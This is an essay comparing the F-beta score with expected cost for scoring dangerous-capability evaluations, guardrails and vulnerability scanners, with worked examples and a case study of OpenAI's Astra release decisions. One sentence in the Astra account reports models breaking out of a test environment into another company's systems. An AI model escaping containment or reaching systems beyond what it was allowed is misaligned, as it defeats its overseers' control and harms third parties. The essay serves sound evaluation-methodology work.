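# Expected cost and the F-beta score in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

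## Background: capability evaluations, their two errors and two ways to score them

A dangerous-capability evaluation is one or more tests of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. Developers run these evaluations on their most advanced models before release and increasingly during training, and the results inform decisions about what to do with the model. An evaluation can err by missing a capability the model has or by reporting one it lacks. Statisticians can combine these two errors into a single figure in more than one way. The F-beta score uses a weight called beta, and expected cost assigns a cost to each error.

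CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". An impressive skill may not meet this definition, and whether it does depends on who is using the model. An explanation of uranium enrichment does little for someone without centrifuges or fissile material, but it may do a good deal for a state that has both.

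The quickest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe to release. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the developer can usually stop there if the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks. Otherwise, the developer can test for a bottleneck, a skill that experts think stands between an attacker and the harm, such as hands-on laboratory technique. Or it can simulate a long stretch of an attack, have novices try the steps with and without the model, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

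Capabilities come in degrees, so somebody has to choose a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards or restrictions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who worries that software developers with no security training might attack critical infrastructure from the inside. Such people can already program and already know the network, so a model that helps with either adds little. They lack a way to spread from machine to machine without getting caught. One possible threshold is therefore the ability to write malicious code that spreads this way and that standard security products would probably miss. Gekker and colleagues want the threshold settled before testing, so that experts resolve their disagreements while designing the evaluation instead of arguing over the results.

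The threshold then has to be translated into a test score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's staff put together a suite of tasks that represent potential misuse and map each threshold to a score on the suite. If a model falls short of that score, they argue that it lacks the capability and needs no mitigations. But the score is a proxy and may not match the model's actual capability.

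### The decisions that rest on the result

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made most of the available decisions about its model Astra within about four weeks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy for severe risks, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development. A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

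On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra and that it had paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training and a continuing hold on the largest planned run. The company said these were also a response to a recent incident in which its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model broadly with stronger protections, but at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers (*Safety overview*,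 2026). Astra therefore went through delay, restricted access and release with safeguards. Developers normally choose the remaining option, release with no special measures, after a clean result, in which testers observed no dangerous capability.

### The two errors

A miss can lead a developer to release a model without the protection it needs. A false alarm can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model and deprive people of its benefits. Gekker and colleagues add that an overly strict evaluation can also do slower harm, because people may no longer trust the alarm when a real danger turns up.

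Misses often happen because testers fail to draw out everything the model can do. The worst behaviour they find sets only a lower bound on the worst the model is capable of, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as biased toward underestimating worst-case risk. False alarms can happen when a test task was in the training data, because the model may reproduce the solution from memory and testers may credit it with a research ability it does not have. OpenAI had this worry about Astra, which had a perfect score on a public benchmark of exploit-writing. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and found that Astra far outperformed its predecessor there too, so the concern about its capability remained.

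One successful attack shows that a model can attack, but even a hundred failures don't show that it can't, because the next attempt or a cleverer prompt might have worked. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi observe in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* that current practice readily produces evidence that a capability is present but rarely gives statistically rigorous evidence that one is absent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have already added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

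Counting errors requires knowing whether each case is dangerous. In this invented example, an evaluation sorts 1,000 cases, 50 of them truly dangerous, as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Truly dangerous** | true positives (TP): 40 | false negatives (FN), the misses: 10 |
| **Truly harmless** | false positives (FP), the false alarms: 95 | true negatives (TN): 855 |

Four proportions come out of this table:

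- The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are truly dangerous, (TP + FN) divided by the total. Here it is 50 in 1,000, or 0.05.
- *Recall* is the share of dangerous cases that the evaluation catches, TP / (TP + FN), here 0.80. The *miss rate* is the rest, 0.20.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 40 out of 135, or about 0.30.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, FP / (FP + TN), here 95 out of 950, or 0.10.

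The last two are easy to confuse. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 10%, yet 70% of the alarms are false. Harmless cases outnumber dangerous ones nineteen to one, so a tenth of the harmless cases is still more than all the dangerous ones.

### Two formulas

The F-beta score is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall: take the reciprocal of each, average the reciprocals, and turn the result back over. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two ingredients, and that blocks an obvious trick. An evaluation that raised an alarm on all 1,000 cases would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those is a respectable 0.53, while the harmonic mean is 0.10. Beta sets the weights, with recall counting β² times as much as precision. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, writes the score out in counts, which in the notation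 of the table gives:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

The numerator is the number of correct alarms multiplied by 1 + β². The denominator is that same quantity, plus β² times the number of misses, plus the number of false alarms. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For the table above, it is 0.43 with β = 1 and 0.60 with β = 2. The second score is higher because the evaluation's recall is much better than its precision, and a larger β gives recall more weight.

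Expected cost begins with prices. The evaluator assigns a cost to every combination of truth and decision and then averages over the cases. If correct results cost nothing, and the false alarm serves as the unit of account, only one price is left to choose. This is the cost ratio r, the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. The formula is then:

Expected cost per case = r × base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

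The first term is the cost of a miss times the share of all cases that are misses. The second is the share that are false alarms, each of which has a cost of one. A lower expected cost is better. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the evaluation in the table has an expected cost per case of 10 × 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.195 false alarms. Over the thousand cases, the total is 195, with 95 from the false alarms and 100 from the ten misses.

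Ferrer thinks expected cost is the better measure, and argued for it again in a journal article, *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025). The guide *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for all classification tasks and advises against F-beta by name. In practice, however, F-beta is among the most popular measures for two-way classification, while Ferrer knows of hardly any field outside speech processing that routinely uses expected cost. F-beta is understandably attractive because people can report it without stating the cost of a miss. But beta still acts partly like an unstated cost, because β² multiplies the number of misses in the formula.

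*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, uses a third quantity with a confusingly similar name, "expected cost per success". This is the total cost of all of a model's attempts at a task divided by the number that succeed. It measures what an attacker spends, not the cost of an evaluation's errors.

### What the cases are

Neither formula specifies what a "case" is, and people who score evaluations use the word for very different things.

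The cases are often items inside an evaluation, such as prompts, outputs or reported flaws in code. For instance, *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents and reports how often the defence flags benign cases as risky and how often it lets risky ones through. Items are plentiful, so the counts are usually easy to get. With code, a reviewer can check which reported flaws are real and may find real ones the report left out, but nobody can count the places in a program without a flaw. This leaves no definite TN, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. F-beta has an advantage here because it doesn't use TN.

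Good scores on items can still provide little information about the model. Suppose the 1,000 cases above were outputs of a single model, and the 50 dangerous ones were working attack programs. The grader missed ten of them, but the forty it caught are more than enough to show that the model can write attack programs, so the evaluation made no mistake about the capability itself.

The cases can also be whole models, which a screen sorts into those above a capability threshold and those below it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes one such screen in its *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, which is written for developers who are behind the leaders. To be treated as safe, a model must, among other things, score substantially lower on cheap benchmarks than human experts and the leading models of an earlier date. The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder screen. According to *A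 Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever the model can do. A screen has a four-cell table in principle, but filling it in requires many models whose true status is known, and dangerous ones are scarce. With three dangerous models in the sample, recall can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

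When OpenAI decided what to do with Astra, it had one model and one verdict, which belongs in one cell of the table. A single decision like this has no table of counts, so it has no precision, recall or F-beta score. Any F-beta score that a developer cites to support a release describes other cases. The developer may also never learn which cell the verdict belonged in, because a world where the safeguards prevented an attack can look the same as one where they weren't needed. Expected cost is easier to apply to a single model, provided someone is willing to replace the base rate with a probability that this particular model is dangerous.

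Expected cost can also score decisions with more than two options, and a release decision looks much more like one of these than a plain yes or no. Ferrer gives the example of a doctor reading a brain scan. The patient either has a tumour or does not, but the doctor can operate, send the patient home or order more tests, and each choice has one cost if there is a tumour and another if there is not.

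A score chosen for one of these settings can be reused in another. For example, a team picks β = 2 for a classifier that reads prompts, and a colleague reuses that value for a screen. The resulting score is then used to argue for releasing a particular model, where a miss may mean a pandemic and a false alarm may mean a month's delay. Is it defensible to use one fixed β across these settings to represent how much worse a miss is than a false alarm?

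## How beta is chosen and what cost ratio it implies

A fixed β could represent how much worse a miss is than a false alarm only if people chose β with that ratio in mind and the F-beta formula then applied the ratio they chose. In recent AI safety papers, researchers sometimes choose β this way, though loosely, but the formula almost never applies their ratio. This is because the number of false alarms that F-beta trades for one miss depends on how well the evaluation did.

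### Values in current use

The fullest argument for a particular β comes from software security. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compared 15 tools that scan code for security flaws, ten of them general-purpose language models. They ran the tools on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications in which they had labelled 676 real flaws by hand. They also labelled 120 traps, which are harmless code that looks dangerous. A tool's report of a flaw counts as correct if it gives the right file, the right type of flaw, and a location within ten lines of the actual flaw.

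Pellew and Raza rank the scanners by F3 because they consider a missed flaw more costly than a false alarm. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender overlooked, and a miss can lead to a data breach, while a false alarm takes minutes of an analyst's time. In their view, F1 implicitly treats the two errors as equally costly. They consider F2, which an earlier benchmark by Fluid Attacks used, good enough for lower-risk projects, but recommend F3 for production software because it weights recall nine times as heavily as precision.

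This is a good argument for a β above 1, but not for 3 in particular. Pellew and Raza don't estimate the cost of a breach or of an analyst's hour, and comparing breaches with minutes of an analyst's time could easily give a ratio in the thousands. They also have a commercial interest in the choice, since they develop one of the scanners, Kolega.Dev, which ranks sixth under F1 and first under both F2 and F3. They disclose this and publish all three scores along with the raw data.

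With β = 3, the F3 ranking of all 15 scanners is the same as their ranking by recall alone, from Kolega.Dev at 0.809 down to SonarQube at 0.065. Kolega.Dev could still deserve first place. Going by the published precision and recall, it found about 210 more flaws than the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and raised about 770 more false alarms. Its errors therefore cost less in total if a miss is more than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and Pellew and Raza's account of the costs implies a higher ratio than that.

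*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives only a short reason for using F2. The paper tests a low-compute monitor that detects harmful prompts by reading the internal states of diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it word by word. Its main tables report accuracy and an average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts. F2 appears in an appendix, where the paper explains it as a preference for catching harmful content "at the cost of slightly more false alarms". That explanation fits any β above 1, so it doesn't show why β should be 2.

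Other papers use F1 with unsafe cases as the positives. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *RePolicy* for a safeguard that reads the record of an AI agent's actions, selects the safety policy that applies and judges whether the agent followed it. They compare it with 19 other systems by average F1 over six benchmarks. One of the six, AgentHazard, contains only unsafe cases in the version they use, so false alarms are impossible and a safeguard that flagged every case as unsafe would score 100%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark can't assess false alarms, but it still makes up a sixth of the average.

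In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank 18 guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, and describe F1 as a "reliable indicator of safety judgment correctness". In their collection, 57% of the prompts are unsafe, so a rule that flags every prompt has a precision of 0.57, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.73. Six of the 18 models have a lower F1 than this on prompts. Some of them may still be more useful than the rule, which would block every harmless user, but readers can't tell that from the F1 scores.

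All four papers score individual items: prompts, responses, flaws in code, or records of what an agent did. None uses F-beta to score verdicts on whole models.

Weak reasons for the choice are common outside AI safety too. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, traced the score through several fields of computing and found many publications that either gave no reason for using it or said that others in the field did so. The name F also seems to be an accident. Someone apparently took it from a different function in the book that introduced the measure, when the measure was brought into text processing at a conference in 1992.

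### What beta originally meant

That book was about information retrieval, the study of how to search collections of documents. In the chapter *Evaluation*, van Rijsbergen (1979) wanted a measure suited to "a user who attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". For example, a lawyer who has to find every relevant judgment will put up with more irrelevant pages than a student who needs one good article.

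To define "importance" exactly, van Rijsbergen assumed diminishing returns. A user might give up one point of precision for one more point of recall, but refuse to make the same exchange a second time. The rate of exchange therefore depends on how much of each the user already has, and β is the ratio of recall to precision at which the user would trade them one for one. In the formula, the value of a little more recall is proportional to β² divided by the square of recall, and the value of a little more precision to 1 divided by the square of precision, so the two are equal when recall is β times precision. (The chapter gives the ratio as precision over recall, but differentiating the formula gives recall over precision.) With β = 2, a search with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.4 gains equally from the same small increase in either. If its recall were lower, a gain in recall would be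 worth more than an equal gain in precision.

This definition concerns two proportions, recall and precision, and doesn't include the cost of an error. The proportions have different denominators, so one point of recall always corresponds to the same number of misses, but one point of precision can correspond to a handful of false alarms or to hundreds, depending on how many documents the search returned. Caring twice as much about recall as about precision therefore doesn't determine how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

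Van Rijsbergen also quotes an earlier researcher, Swets, who wanted a single number for how well a search system distinguishes wanted from unwanted items, with cost left "for separate consideration". Swets thought that once people had such a number, they could reasonably ask how many dollars a given gain in effectiveness was worth. He had a measure other than F-beta in mind, drawn from statistical decision theory, but he explicitly separated effectiveness from cost. Arguing for F3 on the grounds that it reflects the cost of errors combines them again.

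### The cost ratio inside the score

β² does have some claim to be a cost ratio. Ferrer subtracts the F-beta score from 1, so that lower is better, and rearranges it. In the notation of the four-cell table this gives:

1 − Fβ = (β²FN + FP) / (β²(TP + FN) + TP + FP)

The numerator is the total cost of the errors when a miss costs β² and a false alarm costs 1. The denominator varies between evaluations, so F-beta is not simply expected cost on another scale. The first part of the denominator is the same for all evaluations, since TP + FN is the number of truly dangerous cases, but TP + FP is the number of alarms, right or wrong, which differs. If two evaluations have the same total error cost, the one that raises more alarms gets the better score. Ferrer calls this an "odd thing to reward", since more alarms are not good in themselves.

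One of Ferrer's examples has 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive, and a classifier with 10 misses and 90 false alarms. If each error has a cost of 1, the classifier's total cost is 100. A classifier that labels every case negative would have 100 misses and the same total cost, so by this measure the first classifier is no better. However, the first has an F1 of 0.64, while the second has an F1 of 0.

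The next step is to find the rate at which F-beta actually exchanges misses for false alarms. Write D for the number of truly dangerous cases. Since FN = D − TP, the score becomes:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / (TP + β²D + FP)

Suppose the evaluation now catches one more dangerous case and also raises x more false alarms. The numerator grows by 1 + β² and the denominator by 1 + x. The score stays the same if these additions stand in the same ratio as the original numerator and denominator, that is, if (1 + β²)/(1 + x) = Fβ. Solving for x gives the number of extra false alarms that exactly cancels one avoided miss. This is the cost ratio that F-beta implies:

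r = (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1

The implied cost ratio r equals β² when the score is a perfect 1 and is larger for any lower score. The invented evaluation in the background section caught 40 of 50 dangerous cases and raised 95 false alarms. Its F2 is 0.60, so r is 7.4, although β² is 4. Its F1 is 0.43, which implies that a miss is 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm, even though people usually describe F1 as treating the two errors equally.

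| | Score of 1.0 | Score of 0.9 | Score of 0.7 | Score of 0.5 | Score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implied r with β = 1** | 1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 3 | 5.7 |
| **Implied r with β = 2** | 4 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9 | 15.7 |
| **Implied r with β = 3** | 9 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 19 | 32.3 |

The same ratio in terms of counts makes it easier to see where the excess comes from:

r = β²/recall + FP/TP

So r rises above β² when the evaluation misses dangerous cases, and rises further with every false alarm per correct one.

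On the RealVuln leaderboard, where β² is 9, the implied cost ratio is about 13 for Kolega.Dev, 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 140 for SonarQube, but the harm from a missed flaw doesn't depend on which scanner missed it. Likewise, if a team raises a screen's F2 from 0.5 to 0.9, the implied cost of a miss falls from 9 false alarms to 4.6, even though nobody decided that misses had become less serious.

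A cost ratio alone is therefore not enough to choose the right β in advance. Solving the formula for β² gives β² = (1 + r)Fβ − 1, so the right β also depends on the score. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm needs a β of about 3 if Fβ will be 0.9, but about 2.1 if it will be 0.5.

An example from Christen and colleagues provides a check on the formula. They compare classifiers on 1,000 objects, of which 300 are positive. One classifier misses 105 positives and raises 12 false alarms, while another misses 20 and raises 148. Both have an F1 of 0.769. The second avoids 85 misses but raises 136 more false alarms, or 1.6 for each miss avoided, and the formula gives the same figure (2/0.769 − 1 = 1.6). The first misses about five times as many positives as the second despite having the same F1, which is a reason not to trust the score on its own.

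### A check from the theory of thresholds

Many classifiers give each case a probability of being dangerous, and somebody has to choose the cutoff above which a case raises an alarm. A known cost ratio determines that cutoff. If a false alarm has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of r, then for a case with probability p of being dangerous, raising an alarm has an expected cost of 1 − p, and not raising one has an expected cost of r × p. Raising an alarm has the lower expected cost whenever p is above 1/(1 + r), so if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 10%.

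Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that when a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can achieve. Chzhen (2019), in *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification*, extended the result to every β, with the cutoff equal to the best achievable Fβ divided by 1 + β². For this cutoff to also minimise expected cost at a cost ratio r, 1/(1 + r) must equal Fβ/(1 + β²), which again gives r = (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1.

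Lipton and colleagues stress that the cutoff depends only on the costs when decisions are based on cost, but under F1 it depends on how well the classifier does on the whole batch. In their example, a case with a 10% probability raises an alarm if that is the highest probability in the batch. If the batch is large and all the other cases have a probability of 50%, the best achievable F1 is about two thirds, the cutoff is about one third, and the same case passes. A prompt filter that worked this way could block or answer a user's request depending on what other people asked.

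In the extreme case, a classifier has no information and gives every item the same probability, the base rate. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a classifier gets its best expected F1 by raising an alarm on every item. With a base rate of 1%, this policy has an F1 of about 0.02 and implies that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm. If the two errors cost the same, the policy with the lowest expected cost would be to raise no alarms. Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in software that assigns subject terms to biomedical articles from a list of 26,853. If the software loses the clues it needs to recognise a rare term, the cutoff that maximises the average F1 over all terms makes it assign that term frequently.

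### Two screens for the same models

Suppose a developer tries two screens on 100 reference models (models whose true status is known), 10 of which have a dangerous capability. Screen A catches more of the dangerous models, but screen B raises far fewer false alarms.

| | Screen A | Screen B |
|---|---|---|
| **True positives** | 9 | 7 |
| **Misses** | 1 | 3 |
| **False alarms** | 18 | 3 |
| **True negatives** | 72 | 87 |
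| **Precision** | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| **Recall** | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| **F1** | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| **F2** | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| **F3** | 0.77 | 0.70 |

B's precision and recall are both 0.70, so its score is 0.70 at every β. A's score rises with β because its recall is much higher than its precision. B scores higher than A under F1 and F2, but lower under F3. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a formula for the β at which two classifiers tie. For these screens it gives β² = 4.95, or a β of about 2.2.

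Screens A and B both have an F-beta score of 0.70 when beta squared is 4.95, but their expected costs are equal at a different cost ratio. A has two fewer misses than B and 15 more false alarms, so the two screens cost the same when one miss is as bad as 7.5 false alarms. The formula for the implied cost ratio gives the same value: (1 + 4.95)/0.70 − 1 = 7.5.

Suppose the developer believes a miss is 6.25 times as bad as a false alarm and sets β to 2.5, the square root of 6.25. A then scores 0.73 and B still scores 0.70, so the developer picks A. But A's errors are as bad as 6.25 + 18 = 24.25 false alarms, and B's are as bad as 3 × 6.25 + 3 = 21.75. By its own estimate, the developer has picked the worse screen. The same happens for any cost ratio between 4.95 and 7.5 if the developer uses the ratio's square root as β.

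The cost ratio implied by F-beta is never lower than β², so the error is always toward more alarms, which someone worried about dangerous models might not mind. But the size of the error depends on the screens' performance. If two screens tie at an F2 of 0.3, each miss counts as much as almost 16 false alarms, even though β² is 4. A developer that wants to be four times more cautious can multiply the cost ratio by four, which lets everyone else see what it did.

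The implied ratio may also be too low. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, F3 gives misses too little weight in any evaluation that scores more than about 0.01. The shortfall is largest for the best evaluations, where the implied ratio falls towards 9.

### What happens when danger is rare

Most prompts are harmless, and perhaps most models will be too, so the base rate of dangerous cases can be low. Piérard and colleagues show that as the base rate approaches zero, F-beta with any fixed β gives the same ranking as precision alone. They conclude that no single β can give the best ranking at all base rates.

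The formula r = β²/recall + FP/TP shows why. If dangerous cases become rarer while recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, an evaluation has fewer true positives and roughly as many false alarms, so FP/TP grows without limit. The first term, the only one with β in it, stays constant and eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

In an invented example, one filter catches 90% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A second filter catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.5%. If one prompt in ten is harmful, the first filter has an F3 of 0.89 and the second 0.52. If one in a thousand is harmful, the scores are 0.30 and 0.34, so the second filter ranks higher even though both filters' error rates are the same as before.

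Expected cost also shifts in favor of the second filter, because fewer harmful prompts mean fewer misses, and false alarms then make up more of the total cost. A person who thinks a miss costs as much as nine false alarms should therefore switch to the second filter. By calculating expected cost, this person can see why to switch and when switching would be a mistake. At one harmful prompt in a thousand, the first filter still has the lower expected cost if a miss costs more than about 37 false alarms. Many people would put the cost of a miss far above that for a filter that guards against help with biological weapons, but F3 would still rank the second filter first. They could raise β until the first filter ranked first again, but they would need a new β for every base rate.

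This is a practical problem for the benchmarks. Harmful prompts are surely much rarer in ordinary use than in *TRACE*, where they make up 57% of the prompts. The applications in *RealVuln* contain about 26 flaws each on average, a higher density than in typical production code, according to Pellew and Raza. In ordinary code the same scanners would produce more false alarms for each real flaw, and precision would affect the F3 ranking more than it does now. Ferrer warns against any comparison of F-beta scores between datasets with different base rates, because changing the base rate changes the weight of each error and so, in effect, changes the metric.

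### Reasons to keep F-beta anyway

F-beta's most practical advantage is that it works when nobody can count the true negatives, as in a search for flaws in code. It also suits document search, where adding irrelevant documents that the search correctly leaves out shouldn't change the score. Christen and colleagues accept F-beta for such problems, but only where the negative class is of no interest.

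But the total cost of the errors can be calculated without true negatives too. It is the number of false alarms plus r times the number of misses, and F-beta already requires both counts. The total number of cases matters only for an average cost per case, and dividing every scanner's total cost by the same number doesn't change the ranking. Without the false-alarm rate, it is hard to predict how many false alarms a scanner would raise on other code, but F-beta doesn't help with that either.

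This advantage disappears for whole models. A developer can count its harmless reference models, and the people who would use a harmless model care whether a screen wrongly restricts it. Christen and colleagues make the same point about medical tests, noting that patients without cancer care a great deal whether a test correctly clears them.

F-beta also has some mathematical support. Piérard and colleagues found that the ranking from any F-beta score satisfies a set of axioms for meaningful rankings of classifiers, whereas rankings from the ordinary average or the geometric mean of precision and recall do not. This partly answers Christen and colleagues' objection that the harmonic mean is an arbitrary choice because a geometric mean would fit van Rijsbergen's assumption of diminishing returns equally well. However, F-beta rankings satisfy the axioms for every β from zero upwards. Screen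 B ranks above screen A under F2 but below it under F3, so the developer can't use the axioms to choose between them.

Piérard and colleagues have a method for choosing β. They rank the classifiers once by precision and once by recall, count the swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other, and look for the β whose ranking lies halfway between. In a medical-imaging competition with 16 entries, this β was 0.43. Any β above about 1.5 gave the same ranking as recall, so precision would not have affected the F2 or F3 rankings there, just as it doesn't affect the F3 ranking on the RealVuln leaderboard. The method makes sense for organisers who care equally about the two rankings, but it isn't meant to reflect the harm from an error, and the β it gives can change when somebody enters another classifier.

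F-beta may also suit people who don't know the cost of a miss. Liu and colleagues, for instance, use F2 only to express a general preference for catching harmful content. Reporting F2 in an appendix alongside precision, recall and the false-alarm rate does little harm. But using it to choose between two evaluations assumes a specific cost ratio between misses and false alarms, even if nobody has worked it out. Uncertainty about the cost of a miss is a good reason to try several values, which is as easy with r as with β.

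The remaining reason is convenience, since a leaderboard needs one number per entry, and Swets already wanted one that people could grasp immediately. Expected cost is also one number, but it requires the organisers to defend a cost ratio, while β can seem like a neutral convention. That convention isn't neutral in its effects, because it moves the organisers' own product from sixth place to first. Christen and colleagues advise against ever reporting the F-measure without precision and recall. Pellew and Raza publish both for every scanner, along with the number of real flaws, so readers can calculate the misses and false alarms and rank the scanners again under any cost ratio.

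## How to compute expected cost from the same results

An evaluator can calculate expected cost from the same counts of misses and false alarms that go into an F-beta score, but must also state the cost ratio r and the base rate expected in actual use. In the previous section's example, screen A caught 9 of 10 dangerous reference models and raised false alarms on 18 of 90 harmless ones, while screen B caught 7 and raised 3 false alarms.

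The calculation has four steps:

1. List the decisions that can follow from the result. Here, the developer restricts a model that sets off an alarm and releases one that doesn't.
2. Put a cost on each pairing of decision and truth. A false alarm costs 1, a miss costs r (say 10), and correct decisions cost nothing.
3. Turn the counts into error rates, and replace the test set's base rate with the one expected in use. Screen A misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 20% of harmless ones. Screen B misses 30% and flags 3.3%.
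4. Multiply each error rate by the cost of that error and by the share of models it applies to, then add the results.

With a base rate of 10%, as in the reference set, A's expected cost per model is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 false alarms. B's is 10 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.033 = 0.33, so A is the better screen. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, A's expected cost is 0.20 and B's is 0.04, so B is better.

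The second step can use zeros even though restricting a dangerous model also costs something. Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* that only differences in cost affect the ranking. If missing a dangerous model costs 12 and correctly restricting it costs 2, the evaluator can enter 10 and 0.

Which of two classifiers costs less can depend on how many cases a team can review. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of AI coding agents, gives an example with two classifiers whose AUCs are 0.7695 and 0.7471. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones across all possible cutoffs. In the example, a team has a million cases a month, of which 1% are positive, and a false alarm costs $10 while a miss costs $100. If the team can review 100,000 cases a month, the classifier with the higher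 AUC saves it about $27,700 compared with the other. If the team can review only 5,000, the classifier with the higher AUC finds 41 fewer positives and costs about $4,500 more.

This example assumes that only the base rate changes between the test and actual use, while the error rates stay the same. That is a strong assumption for dangerous capabilities, because the models a developer worries about are newer than the reference models, and the evaluation may miss more of them.

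### Comparing an evaluation with no evaluation

It is hard to tell whether an expected cost of 0.28 is good. Ferrer recommends dividing it by the cost of the better of two blind policies, which are to flag every model or to flag none. Flagging none misses every dangerous model, at a cost of r × base rate. Flagging all of them raises a false alarm on every harmless model, at a cost of 1 − base rate. This gives:

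Normalised expected cost = expected cost / the smaller of (r × base rate) and (1 − base rate)

A perfect evaluation has a normalised expected cost of 0. A value of 1 means the evaluation is no better than a blind policy, and a value above 1 means the developer would do better without it.

With r = 10 and a base rate of 10%, the better blind policy is to flag everything, which costs 0.9. Screen A then has a normalised cost of 0.31 and screen B 0.37, so both do better than flagging everything. If only one model in a thousand is dangerous, flagging nothing costs 0.01, and the normalised costs rise to 20 for A and 3.6 for B, so both do worse than flagging nothing. Out of 10,000 models, A would catch 9 of the 10 dangerous ones, which saves as much as 90 false alarms cost, but it would also restrict 1,998 harmless models.

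Even very accurate classifiers can have this problem. *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024) describes a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent transactions and 99% of legitimate ones. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, 91% of the detector's alarms are false. It has a lower expected cost than flagging nothing only if a missed fraud costs more than about ten times as much as a false alarm.

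Other ways of rescaling the cost can make a weak classifier look good. Lombardo and colleagues propose weighted accuracy, which counts each positive case r times and reports the share of the total weight that the classifier gets right. In their example, 20 of 100 cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. A classifier with 5 misses and 30 false alarms has a weighted accuracy of 71%, only slightly above the 69% for always raising an alarm, though far above the 31% for never raising one. Its normalised expected cost is 0.94, which shows more clearly how little it improves on always raising an alarm.

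### Where each screen is the cheapest choice

The developer can also work out which policy has the lowest expected cost at each value of r, rather than fixing r in advance. The best policy changes at break-even cost ratios, where two policies have the same expected cost. At a base rate of 10%, for example, flagging nothing costs 0.1r and using screen B costs 0.03r + 0.03, so they break even at an r of about 0.43.

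| Cheapest policy | r at a base rate of 10% | r at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag nothing** | below 0.43 | below 47.6 |
| **Screen B** | 0.43 to 7.5 | 47.6 to 832.5 |
| **Screen A** | 7.5 to 72 | 832.5 to 7,992 |
| **Flag everything** | above 72 | above 7,992 |

Every boundary in the last column is 111 times the one beside it. At a base rate of 10% there are 9 harmless models for each dangerous one, and at 1 in 1,000 there are 999, which is 111 times as many. The cost ratio and the base rate therefore affect the choice only through one combined quantity, which Ferrer calls α:

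α = r × base rate / (1 − base rate)

α is the cost of missing every dangerous model divided by the cost of flagging every harmless one. Screen B is cheapest when α is between about 0.05 and 0.83, and screen A when it is between 0.83 and 8, whatever the base rate.

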